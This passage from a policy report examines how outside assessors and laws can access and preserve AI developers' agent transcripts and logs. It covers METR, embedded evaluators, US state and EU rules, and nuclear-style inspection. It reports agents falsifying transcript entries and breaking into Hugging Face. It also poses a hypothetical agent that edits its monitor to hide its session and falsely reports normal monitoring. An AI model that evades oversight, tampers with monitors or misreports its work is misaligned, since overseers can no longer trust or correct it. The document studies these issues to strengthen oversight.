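An outside body that read the records faster would still see only what the developer had stored. A post of 6 October in METR's *Updates* argues that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Faster reading would not recover any part of a log that an agent had deleted.

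Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, doubts that documents are the right place to start. He said that giving an auditor a million documents is the same as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The volume of documents is less of a problem than it used to be, now that models can read them, but he still seems right that auditors mainly need access to people. Only OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, can explain why they let an ExploitGym run continue in June.

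### What an auditor may conclude

How much an assessor needs to read depends on what it wants to be able to conclude. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor can rule out deception on anything that matters. The third column below is an inference about what those definitions imply for activity records.

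| Level | What the auditor may conclude | What this would require of activity records | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | Summaries and extracts that the developer picks | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with less reliance on its statements | Enough original transcripts and logs to check those statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
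| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Free choice of records, and tests of whether any are missing | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Records that the developer could not have altered or left out unnoticed | Not yet feasible |

By this measure, the *Frontier Risk Report* covered whole companies, as AAL-2 requires, but METR relied on the companies' word about internal incidents, which is closer to AAL-1. METR's October proposal would clearly meet AAL-2 and go some way towards AAL-3. An assessor cannot reach AAL-4, however much access it has, while the developer writes and stores every copy of the record, because a deceptive developer could falsify the records before the auditor arrived.

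Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in a personal capacity that companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to game them, so an auditor who certified the results would give unproven claims more authority.

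Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators then try to verify or falsify those claims in public reports.

The disagreement is smaller for records than for risk in general. Cotra has in mind claims like "Our model would never try to seize control," which no archive can settle. But an auditor could already use transcripts and network logs to check a claim about events, such as "No internal agent reached the open internet without permission in March." Audits of activity records could therefore start before the science matures and before anyone agrees on how to audit safety.

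### Keeping copies or reading in place

An assessor who takes away copies of a developer's records becomes a second custodian of them. METR has been one for some time, because every test of an unreleased model produces a transcript.

METR has strict confidentiality rules. In February 2026, METR (2026) described six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can generate or read the model's output. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns staff that calendar entries can appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. It also warns them against denying that METR has access to something, because if they deny it in one case, staying silent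 in the next could suggest that METR does have access. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor judged its security controls to be suitably designed at one point in time.

The following month, METR had a break-in. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that one of its researchers had been running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind an AI-written login page that failed and let anyone in. An attacker found the machine, asked an agent for its access key, and used the key over three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of model access. The developer had given METR this access for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work also produces huge volumes of traffic and odd errors. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR believes the attacker took nothing except the key.

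The incident in May came much closer to the records. METR's public transcript viewer let visitors query a database, and a bug let them reach unpublished material in it. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some sensitive model output. Attackers who seemed to want access to frontier models were probing METR's systems at the time and had some incidental contact with the viewer. METR took the viewer offline after a tip-off and restored it a few days later, still unaware of the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read anything private.

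This happened more because somebody put files in the wrong place than because METR's rules failed, and any custodian will make such a mistake sooner or later. It is worse at an assessor because one mistake may expose several developers' secrets.

Developers have mishaps too. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. No one has reported that the systems held activity records. Still, the episode undercuts the assumption that records are safe as long as they stay with the developer,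 because a developer's security depends partly on its outside suppliers, whether or not it lets an assessor in.

The main argument for giving assessors copies is verifiability. A developer can't quietly edit a transcript that someone else already has. The assessor can also return to it when a new question comes up, show it to a second expert, or analyse it with a model from an unrelated company. An assessor who reads transcripts on the developer's machines can do none of this once the visit ends, and the developer may be able to see what the assessor searched for.

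But a second copy can be stolen too, and developers will presumably show less if copies of the records leave their premises. An organisation that wanted to read 576 billion tokens a day on its own premises would need a data centre, or would have to send the transcripts to another AI company.

Reading in place therefore seems better for most of the records, provided the assessor can take something away. For most files, a fingerprint would be enough. For the few hundred transcripts on which a report's conclusions rest, the parties could put an encrypted copy in escrow, so that the evidence remains available after they stop working together. Neither measure would have made METR's May incident any worse.

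### Who pays and who can end the visit

METR is funded by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million. It does accept free model access from the companies it assesses, and the October proposal would make it depend on them much more. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, reading at the full rate would cost $576,000 a day and use up the $71 million in about four months. The developer would therefore almost certainly have to provide the model access for the reading, whoever pays METR's staff.

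Anthropic pays another of its evaluators directly. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic had said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client, but the people it hires for this work may feel less secure. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in reassuring findings.

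Brundage and colleagues would deal with this by making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

Besides the problem of money, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. He argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR on those grounds, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors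 who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't remove them.

The best feature of embedding evaluators is that people who stay for months learn where the records are, but a long stay could also make them less independent. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that giving evaluators desks among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, but the new ones would have to learn where the records are.

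The terms have been changing quickly, and not all in one direction. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication. Amodei had also promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

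Five days later METR published a review it had begun under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Transluce, one of the four, agrees that its access is not employee-like. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement in unusual detail.

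| Arrangement | What the assessor can read | Can the developer stop publication? | What the developer can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | Output of internal models, and information that each company provides | No, but a company could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | One internal report | Yes | Any part |
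| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, much as an employee can | No | Certain sensitive findings |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs | Yes, for results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI pays it nothing beyond the cost of computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every such agreement could copy this rule, which is easy to adopt and useful because it lets readers see the limits of the evidence. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a much bigger concession, because outsiders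 have no other way to study those models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the managers will read them, though nobody outside the organisation will.

### Too few assessors

Even a developer that wanted to open all its records would have trouble finding outsiders to read them. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations are "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development and cannot keep up with the assessments that companies and governments ask for. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, METR published an evaluation of a new Claude model, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, the results of three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring, and testimony to the US Senate. For part of that period, it also had six people inside Anthropic. Placing six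 people at each of six companies would take 36, and METR's website lists about 30 technical staff.

Chiodo proposes an even higher standard, arguing that an audit team should match the development team role by role, because auditors can't assess work that none of them knows how to do. AI can take over much of the reading, but people still have to check what it writes.

### The deadline of 31 December

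Demand for assessors is about to jump. In September 2026 six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed a White House accord on AI safety that contained four commitments and no dates. In early December the White House published dates. As Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, each company will do the following:

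- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The pledges are voluntary, unlike the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028, and the auditors have no deadline. Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit.

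None of the five commitments mentions records, so they leave open whether the auditor may read transcripts or only summaries, who selects the material, whether the auditor may keep copies, and how long the company must store anything. A company could keep all five commitments while hiring an auditor on 31 December, deleting its agents' transcripts after 30 days, and letting the auditor start work in March, when the transcripts from January would be gone.

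## California, New York, Illinois and the European Union: what the law makes developers report and keep

Unlike the voluntary White House accord, the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union are binding. All four cover at least some internal deployment. They require developers to write reports about risks and incidents, and to keep some of what they write. The agents' transcripts stay with the developer, and none of the three state laws sets a minimum time for keeping them.

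### Three state laws with shared definitions

California's SB 53, the first of these state laws, has applied since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives its text. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that bring it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its rules on safety frameworks and audits do not apply until January 2028.

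The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Models trained with less are exempt, however capable they are. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so a model kept inside the company doesn't require one. But a large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

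The duty to provide summaries is weaker than it sounds. In California the developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule on its own, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it. And a developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for them.

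Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm, either a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even if it causes no harm, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

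Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody was hurt. The agents might have been deceiving OpenAI, or just using every means available to solve the task. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR found the falsified transcript entries. Those entries make deception easier to argue, but they don't settle whether catastrophic risk increased, and the duty doesn't apply if even one condition is unmet.

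When the duty to report applies, California gives developers 15 days from discovering the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. The report could fit in one paragraph, since it needs a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' forms also include a question about whether internal use was involved.

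The record-keeping rule concerns redactions. A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a developer states in its framework that internal agents exceeded their permissions 40 times last year, and redacts the number, it must keep the number for five years but can delete the transcripts of those 40 incidents.

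New York considered requiring much more of developers. An early State Senate print of the RAISE bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development and evaluation. Developers would have had to undergo an annual audit, record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of increased risk. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack far better than the final one does.

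The early bill also let the attorney general read the developer's safety protocol with almost no redactions. In the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, does not require developers to keep test records or undergo an audit. However, the department has broad power to make rules, so it could perhaps restore some of these provisions without a new statute.

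### What auditors may see in Illinois

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" to check whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. This is the only right of access in the three state laws that might cover a transcript.

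The auditor's access depends on what the developer promises in its framework. If the developer promises that a monitor checks every internal agent, the auditor can reasonably ask for transcripts to see whether the monitor worked. The auditor has a weaker claim to them if the developer promises only "appropriate oversight". Because the developer writes the framework, it has some influence over what its auditor may read.

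The developer can also require the auditor to read the records only on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and removing material. These restrictions protect the records well, but an auditor who can't take anything away, perhaps not even a list of file fingerprints, has no way to tell a year later whether the developer has changed the files.

The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the same version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, that access is also redacted. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them, but it doesn't give the state a right to demand them. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed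 plus five years. A model that never leaves the company is never deployed in the Act's sense, so it isn't clear how long the developer must keep the report on an internal model.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models probably apply to models used only inside the company that built them, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The duties begin when a company places a model on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, including for the provider's own use. An internal coding agent is a model connected to tools, so it would usually qualify. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think agents that speed up commercial model development shouldn't count as that.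 These boundaries are untested.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out the details. Most leading developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused. A signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The signatory must then send updates and a final report with an analysis of the causes. It must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years, and its wider safety documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

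The EU's AI Act requires a good deal more than the American states do, but most of it is still documentation that the developer writes. A company that summarised a transcript in its incident file and then deleted the transcript might well argue that it had complied. The Act does require automatic logs, kept for at least six months, for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, but an agent that writes training code doesn't normally fall into that category.

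The AI Office can ask for further documents and access to a model, but Kwon and Casper object that a regulator has to know what to ask for. The detailed report on a model's capabilities and safety tests is due when the model goes on the market. For a model used only internally, the Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety processes, so it may not know which records exist.

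OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* contrasts this disclosure with the weakness of the state laws, but treats the European duty to report as less certain than the contrast suggests.

| Law | Does it cover internal deployment? | What must developers report, and when? | What must they keep, and for how long? | Who may demand the underlying records? |
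|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, through frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Information redacted from published documents, for five years | Nobody, under the reporting rules |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | The same as California | Nobody, under the reporting rules, though the regulator can make new ones |
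| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, as in California | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours; an audit report each year from 2028 | The same, plus the audit report while the model is deployed and for five years after | The auditor, where reasonably necessary; the state gets a redacted report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the model is part of a system the developer uses | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Incident documentation for at least five years; other safety documentation for at least ten years after release | The AI Office, on request |

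All three states also want a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

### One incident after 15 days and after a year

The state laws cover reporting in much more detail than record-keeping. LaRoche's central criticism in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) is that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must preserve.

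In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large developer tells an agent on 1 March 2027 to speed up a training job. The agent finds that the monitoring software is slowing the job, so it edits the monitor's settings to exclude its own session. It tells the engineer that monitoring is working normally and carries on for nine hours. The security team discovers the edit that evening, and the company's lawyers decide it is a critical safety incident. The company routinely deletes transcripts after 14 days and network logs after 90, and nobody thinks to stop the deletions.

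| Record | On 16 March 2027 | On 1 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the states | Filed in New York and Illinois by 4 March; due in California today | In the states' files |
| The agent's transcript | Deleted yesterday | Gone |
| Network logs | Still there | Gone since 30 May |
| The company's own investigation | Whatever it chose to write down | Whatever it chose to keep |
| Risk summary for the states | Perhaps not due yet | In the states' files, if the company made an assessment |
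| The states' public reports | None | Anonymised totals from California and New York |

The company has met every deadline, and the only record of the agent's reasoning disappeared the day before California's report was due. When the Illinois auditor asks for the transcript in 2028, the company can truthfully say that it no longer exists. All three laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. But if the company's short and plain statement was false, the evidence that would have proved it false is gone.

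This incident may not be serious enough for the EU's Code, because the agent hurt nobody and didn't break into anything outside the company. The Hugging Face attack was a cybersecurity breach, which fits the Code's categories quite well but the states' definition badly. A developer subject to all four regimes could therefore have to report one incident only to the states and another only to the EU.

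A real company would probably save the transcript, if only because its own engineers would want to know what happened. American law also generally requires companies to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation. So LaRoche's gap matters most for incidents that a company misjudges at the time. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board in late May 2026 but did not understand its importance until July. If OpenAI had been deleting transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the ones from May before anybody knew to look for them.

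### What the laws miss inside a company

Kwon and Casper trace these weaknesses to the assumption that a company first develops a product and then releases it. The state laws require a developer to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the word. A model can go from an experiment to daily use over a couple of months without anyone having to ask at any point whether the use has become extensive.

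Internal models also change more often than companies have to report on them. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do things that nobody has assessed. The company decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure, and it could judge each one too small.

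Finally, a regulator has no independent way to find out which internal models exist. New York and Illinois make large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run. SB 53 and SB 315 protect staff who report dangers, so an employee could reveal an incident that the company left out. The employee would have to recognise the problem and accept some risk to their career. The protections apply to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, which might not include the engineer in the invented case.

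Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This is the right focus, but a regulator would have to rely on the developer's description. A threshold based on the computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, but would sometimes cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. They also suggest continuous logging, with auditable records of changes to a model, its evaluations and its incidents, and periodic inspections by the regulator. Of their proposals, this comes closest to answering LaRoche, although the records they list don't include transcripts.

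The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has worked instead on the quality of the reports. Its guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, proposes a single standard for internal-use risk reports that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Code. A developer would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that doing so was safe. Indicators of insider threats would go mainly to regulators in confidence. Requiring a report for each such model, rather than on a fixed schedule, deals with part of Kwon and Casper's complaint about timing. The report would also give an auditor definite claims to check, but the developer would still write it, and the auditor would need the records to check those claims.

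*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a similarly moderate line. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The principle in the title is sensible, but SB 53 currently relies much more on trust than on verification. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and can review them, but the law gives it nothing to compare them with.

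California's legislature has tried to strengthen verification. LaRoche reports that in August 2026 it passed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which then went to the governor. AB 1405, as introduced, would have the state enrol AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes SB 813 as a proposal to give developers protection against liability claims if they complied with third-party standards, even standards not in any statute. Such a standard could include a minimum period for keeping transcripts, which a developer might accept to gain the protection. The risk is that developers would favour the least demanding standards.

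### What a court can compel

Courts can order AI developers to keep records, a power that the state agencies lack. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would erase the evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely.

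OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Some users tried to intervene and failed. The court answered that preserving data is different from disclosing it. The logs stayed with OpenAI, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and saving them did not automatically give the publishers access. A district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new chats ended in late September by agreement between the parties, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

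The privacy objection was serious, because people tell ChatGPT about their health and their marriages. It is weaker for internal deployment, where most of the people in the transcripts are employees at work, though agents may also handle customers' data. The order is also a useful precedent because it stopped OpenAI from deleting records but didn't give anyone else a copy, and people tend to lump those two powers together.

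But a court can act only when somebody sues or prosecutes, and it can't recover records the company has already deleted. The hypothetical agent that switched off its monitor harmed nobody outside the company, so there might never be a plaintiff.

Companies have another reason to keep records since the attorney general, Todd Blanche, issued a memo to federal prosecutors on 3 December 2026. It tells them to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did and what people told those systems to do. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo specifically tells prosecutors to examine whether it was reasonable to choose zero data retention, where an AI provider stores no prompts or outputs. Prosecutors should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions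 across different systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

The memo creates no new duty to keep records, and it applies when prosecutors are already investigating a company. Still, a general counsel who reads it will probably be reluctant to approve a 14-day deletion schedule for the records of agents that can edit their own monitors.

### The case for reporting without custody

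The states have good reasons not to collect the raw records. Reports take little work, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the less a report requires, the more kinds of incident a law can reasonably cover. They propose that developers send a simple notice while still dealing with an incident, and the details afterwards. They also want agencies to have investigative powers for cases where nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

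Reports are also safer to hold than transcripts. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and limit which officials can read them. A break-in at the California office would expose summaries and short statements, but not the passwords and research that transcripts contain. Arnold and Llerena worry more that the secrecy goes too far, because some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments and could keep a warning from the federal officials best placed to act on it.

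States might also be unable to read the records they received. Akerman, a law firm, observes that SB 315 draws on the expertise of private auditors because the state may lack its own. AI Frontiers similarly doubts whether state attorneys general and courts have the specialist knowledge to oversee complex AI systems. METR's staff have that knowledge, but they could get through the Hugging Face transcripts only by having a model do most of the reading. A state emergency office that received hundreds of billions of tokens a day could not read them or properly protect them.

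These are strong arguments against moving the records into a state office. They are much weaker against making the developer keep them. A retention rule creates no second copy, though it does leave the existing one exposed to theft for longer, and the regulator doesn't have to read anything until there is a reason to. Nor is storage a serious expense. Suppose a developer's agents produced 576 billion tokens a day, the amount METR has proposed to be able to read:

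576 billion tokens × about 4 bytes = 2.3 terabytes a day, or about 840 terabytes a year

Assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a full year of transcripts would cost around $17,000 a month. Network logs and snapshots of the agents' machines would raise the cost, perhaps to several times that amount, but the total would still be trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

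The states could therefore close most of LaRoche's gap with a short amendment requiring developers to keep internal transcripts and the matching system logs for a year, and to stop deleting anything connected with an incident once someone has reported it. An agency or auditor would still have to rely on the developer's assurance that the files were unaltered. But in the invented case, the transcript would exist on 1 March 2028, and deleting it before then would have been an offence.

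## Government inspectors and accident investigators: nuclear plants, aircraft and the bills before Congress

A retention rule would preserve the transcripts, but someone with the power to open them would still have to read them. In two other dangerous industries, the US government does this itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) permanently stations inspectors at power plants, where they read the operator's records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of records only after an aircraft crashes. The main AI bills before Congress mostly resemble the nuclear model, although two would use private inspectors.

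### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The NRC began posting resident inspectors in 1978 and expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island the next year. Most sites have at least two. The inspectors are federal employees, and the NRC normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

Under long-standing rules, the operator must give NRC inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Inspectors can go anywhere a regular employee can, and just as quickly, after the same security and radiation checks. Staff must not warn each other that an inspector is coming. The operator must also let the NRC inspect any record related to its licence, so an inspector can stand in the control room, read its log, and look through the faults that workers have reported.

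The plant's operator keeps the records. It must protect them against tampering and loss, and keep many of them until the NRC ends the plant's licence. Information it gives the NRC or must keep by law has to be complete and accurate in every way that matters. Inspectors generally read much more than they copy, partly because a copy in a federal file can become a public record that anyone may request. But their published reports list the documents they reviewed, so a later investigator can ask the plant for the same ones.

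If a backup pump at a nuclear plant fails its monthly test, an inspector can compare the fault report with the control-room log and the maintenance history, then examine the pump and talk to the technician. If the log shows the pump running on a day when the technician remembers it being disassembled, either the log or the technician's memory is wrong. An inspector at a frontier AI developer could similarly compare an agent's transcript with the network log and question the engineer who gave the agent its permissions. The inspector would also be there before anything had gone wrong, and could choose a run that nobody had prepared for examination.

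Inspectors can still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout the years the hole grew. The previous autumn, the operator, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone a shutdown for an inspection. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million.

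Davis-Besse illustrates the limits of having government inspectors on site. The inspectors could have looked at almost anything, but there was too much to look at, and some of what the company told the NRC was false. Because the company had a duty to keep and provide accurate records, the government could punish it afterwards. An inspector at an AI lab would need the lab to have the same duty, since access is of little use if the lab can lawfully delete the transcripts.

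### The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the nuclear model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

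Testing a model differs from inspecting records because a test produces new transcripts as part of the evaluator's own experiment, while a resident inspector reads what the plant recorded on ordinary days. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, but doesn't mention logs or transcripts. Hashim and colleagues don't mention them either. If the evaluators' rights covered only the models, they could work inside a lab for a year without reading its records.

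That would be a strange result, because some of the bill's most ambitious provisions would be very hard to enforce without activity records. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". To check whether a person really reviewed an agent's change to the training code, an evaluator would need to see permissions, approvals and transcripts, because testing the finished model wouldn't reveal it.

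The sponsors can still settle this, since Beyer said they were seeking comments on the text. They could spell out a right to read past transcripts, a minimum period for keeping them, and rules on what an evaluator may copy. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. A duty to keep records could start much sooner, since companies already have the logs and would only have to stop deleting them.

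### The FRONTIER Act: private verifiers whose files the government can open

On 23 July 2026, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a proposal by six House members from both parties for independent audits, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. This is almost certainly the first version of the FRONTIER Act, because LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill went to committee on the same day. (Reuters also covered the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model. That bill is about stopping models rather than reading their records.)

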